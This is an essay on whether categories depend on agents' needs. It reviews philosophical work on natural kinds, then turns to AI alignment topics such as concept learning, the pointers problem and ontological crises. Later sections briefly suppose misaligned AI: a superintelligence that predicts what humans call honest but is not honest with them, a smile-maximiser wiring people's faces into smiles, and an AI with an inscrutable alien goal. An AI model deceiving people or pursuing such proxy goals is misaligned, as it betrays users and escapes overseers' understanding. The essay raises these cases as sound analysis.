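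Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, replaces goals with questions. *Condensation* explains that Shannon's information theory is about encoding information when you have to encode all of it, while Eisenstat's theory is about organising information when you will need only some of it later and don't yet know which part. According to *elementary condensation*, the theory implies roughly that any two agents who organise the same data well enough will agree on what concepts it contains. This is a promising way to get agreement without mentioning what anyone wants. But how well the data is organised depends on which questions are likely to come up, so someone still has to specify a range of questions, as well as what the separate pieces of data are.

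A designer sets a robot's range of goals by choosing which tasks to train it on. Evolution and habitat largely set the range for an animal, which has to find food and avoid predators whether or not it is hungry today. An agent that expects to receive its goal later has to rely on its own beliefs about what that goal might be. Two robots that one designer trained on the same household errands might share nearly all their categories, so we would learn more from finding the same categories in agents whose goals came from unrelated sources.

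## If needs choose our categories, can any category be objective?

Even if agents with unrelated goals shared their categories, philosophers would still disagree about whether those categories were objective. They discuss this question in debates about natural kinds, usually with scientists in mind, who choose their categories partly according to what they want to predict and explain. Nearly everyone in these debates accepts some form of the selection claim, but they disagree about what follows from it.

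### What realists believe

Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, defines realism about natural kinds as the view that facts about which kinds are natural are mind-independent, meaning that they don't depend on our aims, concepts or mental abilities. To tell whether a theory is realist, we can imagine a universe with the same stars, rocks and particles as ours, but people with different interests. A realist would say that the natural kinds there are the same as ours, at least outside the human world, while an anti-realist would say they could be different.

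An anti-realist of this sort can accept that gold atoms exist, that they all have 79 protons, and that causes and their effects don't depend on what we think. She denies only that "gold" would be a natural kind, and "things within three metres of the path" would not, whatever we were like.

A theory of natural kinds can depend on us explicitly, for instance by defining natural kinds as the groupings that help us achieve our ends. It can also depend on us implicitly, as when someone defines natural kinds as groups with a certain causal structure but believes this definition is correct only because of how people think or what they value. Franklin-Hall counts a theory as realist only if it avoids both forms of dependence.

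Khalidi (2023) argues in *Natural Kinds* that real kinds can depend on minds, because minds are part of the world. Money exists only because people accept it as payment, and people created the domestic dog by selective breeding. But economists can still make discoveries about money, and vets about dogs, and both can be wrong. So even if the content claim is true of a category, meaning that its definition refers to someone's needs, the category may still be real.

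### Clusters and their causes

The best-known alternative to the old idea that every natural kind has an essence comes from Richard Boyd (1991). He defines some kinds as "homeostatic property clusters", by the properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so. For example, living cells grow, reproduce, use energy and respond to their surroundings because their parts work together to keep them stable. A cell may lack one of these abilities and still be a cell. As with natural latents, we can learn about some of a cell's properties from others, but Boyd's definition also includes the cause of the clustering.

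This theory fits easily with the selection claim. A biologist's interests may explain why she studies cells rather than clouds, but they don't explain why a thing that grows and uses energy also tends to reproduce.

However, requiring a mechanism seems too strict. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin, and physicists know of no mechanism that keeps these together. Very different mechanisms also sometimes produce the same cluster. Khalidi's example is male and female animals, whose sex is determined by chromosomes in humans but often by temperature in reptiles. He therefore keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but drops the requirement of a mechanism. On his account, a kind is a node in a causal network, a property or set of properties that regularly causes others. An electron's charge, for instance, causes it to attract protons and to swerve in an electric field.

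Boyd came to describe natural kinds as mind-dependent, although many philosophers treat his theory as a form of realism. In his later work he held that a kind is natural when a discipline's practices fit the causal structure of the world. Disciplines have different aims, so a kind can be natural for one discipline but not for another. Franklin-Hall classifies this view as anti-realist because it implies that the natural kinds would have been different if we had developed different projects.

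Khalidi thinks Boyd draws this conclusion too quickly. Botanists study photosynthesis and psychologists don't, but this doesn't make photosynthesis real only for botanists. If a discipline aims to find the divisions in its subject, its interests can lead it to real kinds. This seems right when interests only direct attention, but Boyd has a stronger case when several slightly different boundaries would fit the causes equally well and a discipline's aims settle which one to use. Khalidi allows that convention may then decide which boundary we single out, but adds that a realist can say all of them exist.

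### Many real divisions

John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" takes this last idea much further. He holds that many different ways of classifying the same things can all be real, even though they often cut across one another. For example, ecologists group lions with ladybirds as predators, while evolutionary biologists group lions with antelopes as mammals. The first grouping helps ecologists predict how a population will change when its food runs short, and the second lets evolutionary biologists predict that both lions and antelopes will suckle their young.

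Khalidi describes a common objection to realism that compares scientists to butchers. American and British butchers divide a cow into different cuts, and it would be foolish for either to insist that their cuts follow the cow's true joints. A promiscuous realist can accept the comparison, because every cut is a real piece of the cow. Khalidi quotes P. D. Magnus's remark that the world has so many joints that we couldn't carve it along all of them. On this view, our needs determine which joints we carve along, but the joints exist whatever our needs are.

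So promiscuous realism is the selection claim combined with realism. Its weakness is that it may count too many categories as real. If every possible division is real, then so is the one between "odd" and "even" berries, and being real is no longer a reason to prefer one category to another.

Khalidi's causal requirement rules out some categories, but it is fairly easy to meet. He would accept a kind in which one property regularly causes just one other. An odd number of features doesn't normally cause anything, so "odd" berries fail the test. But if someone began paying for odd berries, their oddness would regularly cause payments, and Khalidi might have to accept them as a very simple kind. He thinks kinds this simple are rare, because a property that causes one thing usually causes many. It may therefore be more useful to ask how much we can infer about a thing from its category than whether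 the category is real.

### Usefulness as a matter of fact

Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist, holds that there is no higher standard for our concepts than the purposes of inquiry and, in a passage Franklin-Hall quotes, that "those purposes are set, not by nature, but by us". She finds two views in his recent work. One is that there are no natural kinds, and the other is that there are natural kinds but they are relative to our ends. She develops the second view into the claim that natural kinds are the categories that would best serve the purposes a community would endorse after a well-informed democratic discussion.

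Kitcher's view goes well beyond the selection claim. A realist can agree that purposes determine which categories we use, but on Kitcher's view serving those purposes is the only way a category can be correct. Franklin-Hall points out a strange consequence. Suppose everyone were clever enough to use our present classification of particles to build terrible weapons. If practical aims count, a different classification would then be best, and so the natural kinds of physics would be different too.

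The example shows that the best category to use may not be the one that describes the world best. Our classification of particles would be dangerous only because it fits how particles behave. People who wanted to avoid the weapons might have good reason to teach their children a less accurate physics, but they would be relying on its inaccuracy to prevent the weapons from being built.

Pragmatism also allows the quality of a category to be objective. *What's a good ontology?* (Constantin, 2015) argues that we can check how good a concept is, but only relative to a goal. For example, image recognition researchers use many measures of how similar two pictures are. Which measure is best is subjective until the researchers agree on a goal, such as correctly labelling a shared set of images. Then they can count the errors. Similarly, anyone can work out how much it helps a learner to know whether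 a berry is ripe, even if they dislike berries themselves.

Constantin describes an agent that assigns a value V(N) to each concept N, and judges a situation by

value = sum over concepts N of V(N) f(N)

where f(N) is how strongly the situation activates the concept. Standing near a lion might activate "tan", "lion" and "danger". The agent can treat adding a concept as one more action. It predicts how it would behave with the new concept, and uses its present values to judge the results. Someone who runs away from every lion might find it worth adding "caged lion" before a trip to the zoo.

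But this agent's goals also depend on its concepts. People can't make civil rights a priority if they have no concept of civil rights, and nobody could want to explore other planets before learning that there were any. Constantin therefore thinks that an agent chooses its concepts gradually, judging each change by the concepts and values it already has. This complicates the idea that needs choose categories, at least for people, but a simple reinforcement learner doesn't need a concept of what it is pursuing.

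### Two best theories with different objects

If we judge theories by their usefulness, different goals may lead us to believe in different objects. Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, argues that two theories about the same subject can each be best for some reasonable scientific goal and yet posit incompatible objects. This could happen even to inquirers with excellent minds and no political disagreements. Because we can't compare our theories directly with the world's objects, we have to judge theories by their successes, which can be of different kinds.

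Scientists often combine many raw measurements into a few variables, which they use to predict some target. They may want to predict the target from what they observe, or to predict what will happen to it if they intervene. For example, stained fingers can help a doctor predict lung disease, because smoking causes both, but scrubbing the fingers won't help the lungs. A variable that combined stains with coughing might therefore predict the disease well but be useless for preventing it. In one of Danks's cases, which uses simulated causal systems, the two goals favoured incompatible sets of variables. This happened whether the researchers wanted to predict the target's value after an intervention or how much it would change.

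The other case comes from research on how to divide the ocean into regions. Climate scientists use indices that summarise conditions in part of the ocean, such as its average surface temperature, to predict the weather elsewhere. Danks argues that different goals again lead to incompatible accounts of which regions there are. He notes that nobody can yet intervene directly on an ocean index, so scientists can't decide between these accounts by changing one region and seeing what happens.

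These cases are good evidence for the selection claim in science, and make it less likely that science will end with a single list of large-scale objects. It is less clear that they count against realism. Two maps that divide the ocean differently contradict each other only if we take each to show the only real regions. Both maps show the same temperature at every point, and a promiscuous realist can accept both sets of regions.

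Danks grants that his argument may not persuade people who think that every large object is nothing more than the sum of its parts. He also considers whether the true theory might be the one that does best on some weighted combination of goals, but he knows of no concrete proposal of this kind, and it is hard to see what would justify one set of weights over another.

### Three ceiling fans and a geranium

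Franklin-Hall wants to keep the pragmatist's link between categories and aims without making natural kinds depend too much on what we happen to want. She starts with a simple pragmatism, in which the natural kinds are the categories that best serve our aims, whatever these are. This gives sensible results in ordinary cases. Species count as natural kinds because they help people watch birds, predict the spread of disease and study genes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's category of things moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because nobody has a use for it.

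The view that our aims determine natural kinds runs into trouble when we imagine people with other aims. If they cared about animals only so as to follow Jewish dietary law, the only natural kinds of animal would be the permitted and the forbidden. If their only aim were to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, the universe would have just two natural kinds, those four objects and everything else. Franklin-Hall thinks three ceiling fans and a geranium can't be a natural kind, whatever natural kinds are.

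A pragmatist might reply that the aim is absurd, not the theory. Franklin-Hall accepts that the aim is peculiar, since it is only a desire to sort things in one way. (The proof that every partition is best for someone used the same sort of aim.) But ordinary aims can produce categories that are just as odd. Police investigating the theft of three ceiling fans and a geranium need a category containing exactly those items. A courier in Paris might want to know which parcels have come within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Both categories are useful, but we learn almost nothing else about an object from knowing that it belongs to one of them.

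One solution is to count only epistemic aims, such as describing the world accurately, predicting what will happen and explaining it. Franklin-Hall calls this the simple epistemic view. It makes natural kinds much less sensitive to our interests, for two reasons that depend on what the universe is like.

One reason is that features occur in clusters. Scientists who care about different features of an animal will often choose the same category because those features belong to the same cluster. The berry was a small example, since its softness, sweetness and fragrance all depended on ripeness.

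The other reason is what Franklin-Hall calls the universe's "multi-use" architecture, in which one sort of part plays a role in many systems. Neurons, for example, occur in animals as different as snails and seals. They vary in many ways, but they all tend to release certain chemicals when they are exposed to certain chemicals, which helps to explain many things that nervous systems do. Someone explaining movement and someone explaining memory would be interested in different behaviour, but both would need the category "neuron". This differs from clustering, which is about features that go together in one thing.

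Even so, different epistemic aims can lead to different kinds. Some features of the immune system vary so much within a species that, in those features, an animal may be more like members of another species than like its own. Patterns of wear on teeth can depend on where an animal lives, so neighbours of different species may share them. If scientists had studied only these features, they would have had little use for our division into species.

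### Categorical bottlenecks

To solve this problem, Franklin-Hall proposes that a natural kind is a grouping that serves both actual inquirers and "neighbouring" ones well, where neighbouring inquirers have somewhat different epistemic aims and mental abilities from ours. She calls these categories "bottlenecks" because many different purposes lead to the same few categories.

A category only has to serve most neighbours well, even if it isn't the best possible one for all of them. To decide who counts as a neighbour, we imagine inquirers arranged by how much they resemble us. Someone who shares all our aims except an interest in wombats is very close to us, while someone who wants to know only how fast animals move relative to one another is much further away.

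Suppose, for example, that each of our neighbours wants to predict one of ten features of animals, and that species is a good guide to all of them except tooth wear and a feature of the immune system. If the neighbours are spread evenly over the ten features, species serve 80% of them well and are natural kinds. But if 60% of the neighbours wanted to predict one of the other two features, species would serve only 40% well and would no longer be natural kinds, even though the animals were the same.

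Franklin-Hall accepts this sort of dependence. She says we determine how to measure the distance between inquirers and how close an inquirer must be to count as a neighbour. Her natural kinds are therefore only partly objective. They would usually stay the same if our aims changed a little, but they depend on which other inquirers we decide to include. Choosing which inquirers to include is much like choosing the range of goals an agent must prepare for.

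The account does exclude categories that are merely familiar. We could have divided the stars into different constellations just as good for navigation. Inquirers who had grown up with another set would find theirs easier to use, so our constellations wouldn't serve most of our neighbours well. Franklin-Hall adds that many of our neighbours are people in the future. Working out a good system of categories takes a lot of effort, so she thinks we should prefer systems that our successors can still use when their interests have changed.

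Anti-realism also leaves room for mistakes. Doctors once believed that childlessness caused delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath in women, and some concluded that hysteria was a natural kind of disease. They were wrong that childlessness caused these symptoms, and so they were wrong that hysteria was a natural kind. Biologists could also know all the facts about animals and still go wrong, if they were so impressed by how much body shape explains about swimming and flying that they overlooked how little it helps with other questions. So an anti-realist can agree that chemistry and biology have made progress in finding natural kinds, even though many people take that progress to be a reason for realism.

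### Why should our categories match nature's?

Franklin-Hall argues that realists face a problem she can avoid. The problem begins with a form of the selection claim that she calls the category influence hypothesis. It holds that scientists' categories depend partly on contingent facts about scientists, including what they want to explain. She cites Robin Hendry's suggestion that if early chemists had cared more about reaction speeds, they might have classified elements by atomic weight as well as by atomic number. Scientists who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge might have classified materials by density.

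We learn which kinds are natural mostly by looking at the categories of successful sciences. But if those categories depend partly on our interests, and the natural kinds don't depend on us at all, why should the two match? Logically, the natural kinds could be any groups of objects, and even ten objects can form 1,023 different groups. Without an explanation, the match looks like what Franklin-Hall calls cosmic good luck. She calls the problem of explaining the match the coordination challenge.

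A realist might answer that scientists with the wrong priorities would make worse predictions, which would lead them to correct those priorities. Franklin-Hall replies by imagining two scientists. One wants to know every detail about each thing, and may put each in a category of its own. The other notices only very broad patterns, and uses much coarser categories than ours. Both can succeed by their own standards, so neither would find out that their priorities were wrong.

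Another answer is that the same deep features of the universe determine both our priorities and the natural kinds. This would explain the match, but Franklin-Hall finds it very hard to believe, because our priorities come from a mix of curiosity, practical needs and what our senses happen to detect. The basic structure of reality would have to be extraordinarily complicated to produce exactly this mix and also ensure that it led us to the right kinds.

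Realists might also use a general principle, such as Boyd's theory, instead of scientific categories to work out which kinds are natural. But Franklin-Hall thinks the same influences affect which principles philosophers accept. Many philosophers want species to be natural kinds because they regard biology as a mature science, and this helps to explain why Boyd's theory is popular. So it would still be a coincidence if philosophers had found the correct principle.

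Her reply about the two unusual scientists shows that success doesn't lead everyone to the same categories, but it doesn't show that success is unrelated to how the world is. A scientist who tried to predict animals' behaviour from whether they were born on a Tuesday would fail by her own standards. The scientist who cares about broad patterns succeeds because those patterns exist, and mammals are as much a cluster as lions are. So successful prediction is some evidence that a category matches a cluster, whatever interests led someone to try it.

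A promiscuous realist can go further and say that there are so many natural kinds that finding some takes little luck. Chemists interested in reaction speeds would have found isotopes, which are forms of an element with different atomic weights. Khalidi counts two of these, uranium-235 and uranium-238, as kinds within the kind uranium. If elements and isotopes are both real kinds, we needn't explain how chemists were lucky enough to find the right classification.

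Franklin-Hall could still ask what makes it correct to say that natural kinds are clusters with causes. A realist might reply that this is just what we mean by "natural kind". We also decided what "metal" means, and copper would conduct electricity whatever we had decided. Franklin-Hall anticipates a reply like this and calls it "a cosmetic remedy only", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher David Lewis. If people with other interests had used "natural kind" for something else, we could insist that they weren't talking about natural kinds, but they could say the same about us.

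If "natural kind" is only a name for clusters with causes, then natural kinds exist and the coordination challenge is mostly harmless. If the term also means that everyone ought to use these categories, the challenge is much harder to answer, because the realist has to explain why they ought to.

Franklin-Hall's own answer is that the correct principle is correct because we would accept it if we thought through all our commitments about natural kinds and made them consistent. We can discover it by examining those commitments, so finding it would not be a coincidence. But she concedes that natural kinds then ultimately depend on our values. Someone who would rather push future generations towards certain questions than leave them widely useful categories might have reason to accept a different principle.

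### Criticisms and a parallel view

In *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, Brigandt objects that the bottleneck account would leave us with very few natural kinds, if any. He takes the account to require that a category serve every possible aim. He seems to misread it, because Franklin-Hall asks only that a category serve most neighbouring inquirers well.

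His other, more serious objection is that we should judge a scientific category by the aims scientists actually have for it, including practical ones, as long as these are legitimate, and not by the aims of imaginary inquirers. For example, biologists have several definitions of a species, and those that separated very similar mosquitoes helped researchers understand how malaria spreads. When biologists recognised the Alabama sturgeon as a separate species, it became eligible for protection as an endangered species. A category may be worth having for reasons like these even if hardly anyone else would want it.

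Brigandt is probably right about which categories scientists should use, but Franklin-Hall is asking what distinguishes a natural kind from a category that is merely useful. The wish to save the sturgeon may be a good reason to choose a definition under which it is a species. It doesn't affect how the fish differs from its relatives, and conservationists could be mistaken about those differences. Brigandt would rather drop the term "natural kind" because he thinks it hides the role of human interests.

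Khalidi makes almost the opposite complaint. He lists Franklin-Hall among philosophers who describe what kinds do for inquirers and avoid saying what they are. He thinks this is a problem because a category helps us explain things only if it reflects which properties cause which, even if knowing that they occur together may be enough for prediction.

This is only partly fair, since Franklin-Hall does appeal to clusters and multi-use parts to explain why bottlenecks exist. But she defines natural kinds by their usefulness to many inquirers, whereas Khalidi thinks they are useful to many inquirers because they are natural kinds. The two would therefore disagree about causal patterns that interest neither us nor anyone much like us, if there are any. Creatures very different from us might, for example, find patterns in what looks to us like noise. Khalidi would count these as real kinds that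 nobody here has noticed, while Franklin-Hall would class them with categories such as animals born on a Tuesday, which she calls pathological kinds.

Slater (2015) developed a similar compromise in *Natural Kindness*. He defines natural kinds as stable clusters of properties, whatever keeps them stable. If something has a few of the properties in a stable cluster, it probably has the rest, and this would still be true under various other circumstances. A field's interests determine which circumstances matter. For instance, people with only Native American ancestors have blood type O or A, because their ancestors happened not to include anyone with the gene for type B. A doctor planning a transfusion can rely on this because nothing she might do would change it. It doesn't matter to her that a different migration thousands of years ago would have made it false.

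So a cluster may be stable enough to be a natural kind in medicine but not in some other field. Slater denies that this lets us "define nature's joints into existence", because once we have settled on a field's standards, we can still be wrong about whether a cluster meets them. He also suggests that some categories, perhaps including "electron", would remain useful however a field's aims changed, as long as it still tried to understand the natural world. These would be natural kinds in a sense that hardly depends on anyone's interests. They closely resemble Franklin-Hall's bottlenecks, but Slater doesn't require every natural kind to be a bottleneck.

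### What doesn't follow from the selection claim

Realists and anti-realists both accept the selection claim, so evidence for it can't settle their dispute. Some people nevertheless take the claim to show directly that nothing is objective.

We can choose a category to suit our needs without deciding what belongs to it. The cold hiker chooses to sort logs by whether they are dry, but sorting them doesn't make them dry. Categories chosen for different purposes can also be compatible. A lion can be both a predator and a mammal, and the ocean can be divided into regions in more than one useful way. Even if a category is good only relative to a goal, we can still be wrong about how good it is for that goal.

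Although each category is best for someone, some let us predict more about their members than others do, whoever is asking. We can predict more about something from knowing that it is wood than from knowing that it is within three metres of the path. The bottleneck account is anti-realist, but it relies on such differences. Without them, inquirers with different aims would have no reason to agree on categories.

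A sceptic could reply that clusters depend on which features we count. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise this problem. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so our observations seem to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Khalidi admits that if we redefined enough other properties to match, we might make grue-like properties cluster as well as ordinary ones do. He suspects this problem may have no satisfactory answer. The problem resembles the charge that calling pressure a natural summary of a gas is circular, and it would apply to every theory of kinds that relies on clusters.

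Franklin-Hall assumes for the sake of argument that some features are privileged regardless of what we think, so her account doesn't answer this sceptic. But she points out a difficulty for anyone who argues from the selection claim that nothing at all is objective. The claim that needs influence categories is a causal claim, and causal claims seem to require facts about what features things have. If no features were privileged, it would be hard to say what it meant for needs to influence anything.

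A weaker version of the no-objectivity claim is still defensible. To call one category better than another, we have to say what it is better for, even if that is just predicting what will happen. Someone who didn't want to predict or explain anything wouldn't be making a mistake about wood if she ignored it. Franklin-Hall's account is compatible with this claim, and Khalidi's doesn't refute it, since he argues that some kinds are real, not that everyone has a reason to care about them.

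This version is much weaker than the claim that categories are arbitrary, and it gives us no reason to expect agents with different needs to have unrelated categories.

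## Can one agent learn categories that depend on another's needs?

A robot has no use for food or, unless it gardens, for the category "weed", but if it works for people, it has to know what they mean by both words. The content claim is most plausible for categories like these. Grass is food for a cow but not for a hiker. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so a poppy can be a weed in a wheat field but not in the garden next door. A botanist who examined only the two poppies couldn't tell which was the weed.

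"Kosher animal" is a less clear case. The book of Leviticus permits land animals that chew the cud and have fully split hooves. This includes cows but excludes pigs, which don't chew the cud. A robot could apply this test without knowing anything about Judaism, though it would have no reason to make this distinction. Like "dry" for the cold hiker, "kosher animal" can be defined without mentioning why people use the category.

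### "Easy to understand"

Some categories depend on the mind of whoever uses them. In an online discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, said he expects an AI to share some of our concepts for predicting nature, such as electrons, but fewer of our concepts for what we can do with things. He expects the largest differences in concepts that involve the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". How easy a problem is depends on who is solving it, and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because they treat easiness as a property of the problem itself. He added that the concept might be general enough for an AI to have something similar.

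For example, most people find it easy to get a simple joke and hard to multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads, while the reverse is true for a calculator. An agent that only had to plan its own calculations would have no reason to sort problems into easy and hard the way people do.

But if the agent deals with people, what they find easy is part of its environment. "Easy" describes a relation between a problem and a mind. Someone thinking about her own work doesn't need to specify the mind, because it is always hers. An outsider does, as in "easy for a twelve-year-old", and can then learn the category by watching twelve-year-olds. Wentworth made a similar argument in reply to Yudkowsky. He thought it obvious that an AI wouldn't apply the concept to itself as people do, but suggested, without much confidence, that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural category for anything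 that predicts humans.

People's categories also affect the world around them. Butchers and caterers act on the category "kosher", so an agent that predicts what shops will stock has a reason to learn that category, even if the agent never eats.

### Do language models know what people find hard?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, came close to testing Yudkowsky's example. They gave more than 20 language models a set of exam questions with the correct answers, asked how hard each question would be, and compared the estimates with the difficulty measured in tests on real students. The rank correlation averaged only 0.28, with 0.41 for school mathematics and 0.13 for medical licensing questions. More capable models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5 scored 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44. The models' estimates were closer to one another than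 to the students' results, and the advanced models tended to underestimate the difficulty.

So a model can be very good at answering questions but poor at estimating how hard people find them. Still, the models had apparently learned a little about students in particular, and weren't just basing their estimates on which questions were hard for the models themselves. When Li and colleagues had the models sit the exams, the questions the models struggled with matched the ones students found hard even less well than the models' estimates did. The estimates also barely predicted which questions a model would get wrong itself. Averaging the estimates each model gave when prompted to imagine students of different abilities raised the mean correlation to 0.35, and GPT-5's to 0.47.

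Later work has found similar problems. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was again the best predictor, this time on a reading and writing test, while GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Other researchers have models answer questions as students would. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), this can preserve much of the order of difficulty, though the extent varies widely between tests. In one example, the typical error was 1.9 on questions whose difficulty ranged only from −2 to 2.

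These results come from general-purpose models that weren't specially trained on students' answers, so they are weak evidence about what a model could learn. The same paper cites work in which features such as a question's complexity and the misconceptions it might trigger predicted the difficulty of new mathematics questions. This suggests that a system can learn the category, but won't learn it automatically as it becomes more capable.

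### Modelling someone's whole world

Learning another agent's categories one at a time may not be enough. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *umwelt* for the world as a particular organism models it. A tick's umwelt contains little more than things to climb on and warm-blooded mammals, which it recognises by a certain smell and by body temperature.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, argues in *The AI is the model* that an AI has to model a person's whole umwelt to know what that person wants. Suppose the AI predicts the world in terms of atoms, and Charlie wants to go to the gym. He doesn't want any particular arrangement of atoms. Steiner calls abstraction "contagious" because, to represent this wish, the AI needs a concept of Charlie as someone who wants things, and also concepts of "go" and "gym" that fit his way of seeing the world.

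He originally hoped to extract a person's values as a separate object, such as a utility function, that engineers could plug into any AI. He now thinks a utility function over complete histories of the world would be far too big to build or use. A planner would have to keep consulting the model of the person instead, so the AI's values couldn't be cleanly separated from the rest of it.

Steiner may overstate how much of another agent's model of the world we always need to know. Von Uexküll worked out which smell and temperature matter to a tick. A vet can learn what nourishes a cow without knowing much about how the cow sees its field. Steiner's argument is stronger for what people want, because they describe their wishes with concepts that depend on many other concepts.

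An observer who ignores someone's umwelt can also misread what she wants. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine Alice, who is looking for coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She could reach the bakery, which is in a courtyard, by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise that any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

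The remedy is to infer her wants and her picture of the city together:

P(wants, picture | route) ∝ P(route | wants, picture) × P(wants, picture)

Suppose we watch Alice in three districts. In two of them, she can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. In the third, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. Assume that 95% of the time she chooses the place she prefers among those she thinks she can reach, and that we start with even odds on which place she prefers. If we are sure she knows she can go through the buildings, the chance that she prefers the bakery is only 5%, because she went to the restaurant twice and the bakery once. If we start with even odds on whether she knows this, the chance that she prefers the bakery is about 90%.

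Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. In the case like Alice's, the program that inferred only rewards was confidently wrong, and the one that also inferred what the person had noticed was right. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% got this case right, and at least 98% got each of the three easier cases right. But the researchers had specified for the successful program which feature of the maze a person might overlook, whereas in a real city Alice might have overlooked any of countless features.

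### Predicting a category and caring about it

This matters for alignment because people have to state what they want in their own categories. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth points out that we value things like trees and other people's happiness, which we infer from what we see. These things are first of all variables in our own models, and some of them may correspond to nothing in the world. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI with a better model of the world may have no variable for ghosts. If it adopts that person's model instead, it will make worse predictions. Wentworth thinks "tree" is an easier case, because even an alien could notice that you can learn about other trees by examining one.

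Even an AI that has the right category may not care about what falls under it. For example, the designer of an ant trap knows what ants treat as food well enough to make them carry poison home. He also knows that the poison won't nourish them, so he understands the category "food for ants" better than the ants do, even though he doesn't want to feed them.

The ant trap comes from a reader's comment about honesty on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 essay that criticizes work on natural latents for rarely dealing with fuzzy concepts like friendship and loyalty. We wouldn't usually call the trap dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as creatures we communicate with. The reader worries that a superintelligent AI could think of us the same way. Such an AI might predict perfectly which statements people would call honest, and still see no reason to be honest with people.

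A category that is good enough for prediction can also fail when an agent pursues it as a goal. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* discusses Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then to build more intelligent machines that value what the first ones recognise. Suppose the training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and boats. A category that includes microscopic smiley faces made of molecules fits them as well as one that excludes them. The difference hardly matters for a program that sorts holiday photographs, because it will never encounter a molecular smiley face. But a powerful machine built to maximise the number of smiles might make little besides molecular smiley faces.

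Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would surely tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile. It probably would, and it could also predict that people would be horrified. But Yudkowsky points out that even a machine whose category of smiles matched ours exactly could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles, because it would have been given the wrong goal.

In some cases people haven't yet decided where a category's boundary is. Terri Schiavo was an American with severe brain damage whose body still breathed, and people argued bitterly over whether to end her life support. Yudkowsky notes that no number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could settle this, because no such case existed then. To learn how we will use the word "dead" in future, an AI may have to predict the outcome of moral arguments that nobody has had yet, and there may not always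 be a fact for it to learn.

### Molecular squiggles

People may also need to learn an AI's categories. Wentworth hopes to use natural abstractions to look inside an AI, recognise its concepts, and redirect it towards a goal that people choose. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, asks what happens if the AI has already developed a goal about "molecular squiggles", a microscopic pattern that nobody else cares about. Its concepts might have changed to track squiggles, and the researchers might no longer understand them. They could check the AI throughout training, but this wouldn't be practical if its concepts changed so easily that the researchers needed to check a trillion times. Soto doubts that this is likely. He also raises the possibility that an AI whose concepts came from ordinary human-scale tasks would find it hard to form such an alien goal.

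Wentworth's answer relied on his argument that a general intelligence can learn almost any natural abstraction when it needs to. He thinks people can do this too, so they could probably understand squiggles once they paid attention to them. He also expects a capable AI to know the general properties of humans already, because these are useful for many purposes.

One reader objected that this treats two different abilities as one. An agent that forms a new concept for its own purposes knows what it is trying to do, but an agent trying to understand another's concept may not know what the concept is for, and there are a vast number of possible purposes. The concept may also depend on many simpler ones. To explain a mortgage-backed security to a medieval farmer, you would first have to explain mortgages, interest rates and tradable debts. The farmer could learn each of these, but an agent with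 limited time and memory may not be able to learn a concept that depends on far more.

This objection seems right, and it's a bigger problem for people learning an AI's categories than for an AI learning ours. An AI that wants to learn what "kosher" means can read centuries of argument by people trying to explain it to one another. No such literature exists for squiggles, so researchers would have to work out the concept from the AI's internal state and behaviour, possibly while the AI was developing new concepts. The objection also applies to natural abstractions, which may be hard to learn if they build on others that we lack. If the AI's goal isn't a natural abstraction, Wentworth's argument doesn't show that we could understand it.

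### When a better model leaves a goal undefined

An agent can have a similar problem with its own goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to the states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning, which he calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

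An agent that seeks only a high reward signal avoids this problem, because the signal stays the same when its model changes. But de Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory, since designers care about the world and the signal is only a proxy for what they want.

He proposes translating each new state into the old ones. If U gives the value of each old state, and φ maps a new state to a probability for each old state, then the value of a new state is the average of U weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as accurately as possible. This is similar to bisimulation but less strict.

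In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. A computer search found the translation below. The last column shows what the same translation would give if the goal were instead to stand one step from the right end.

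| New location | Old location | Worth if the goal is the right end | Worth if the goal is one step from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

So the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model.

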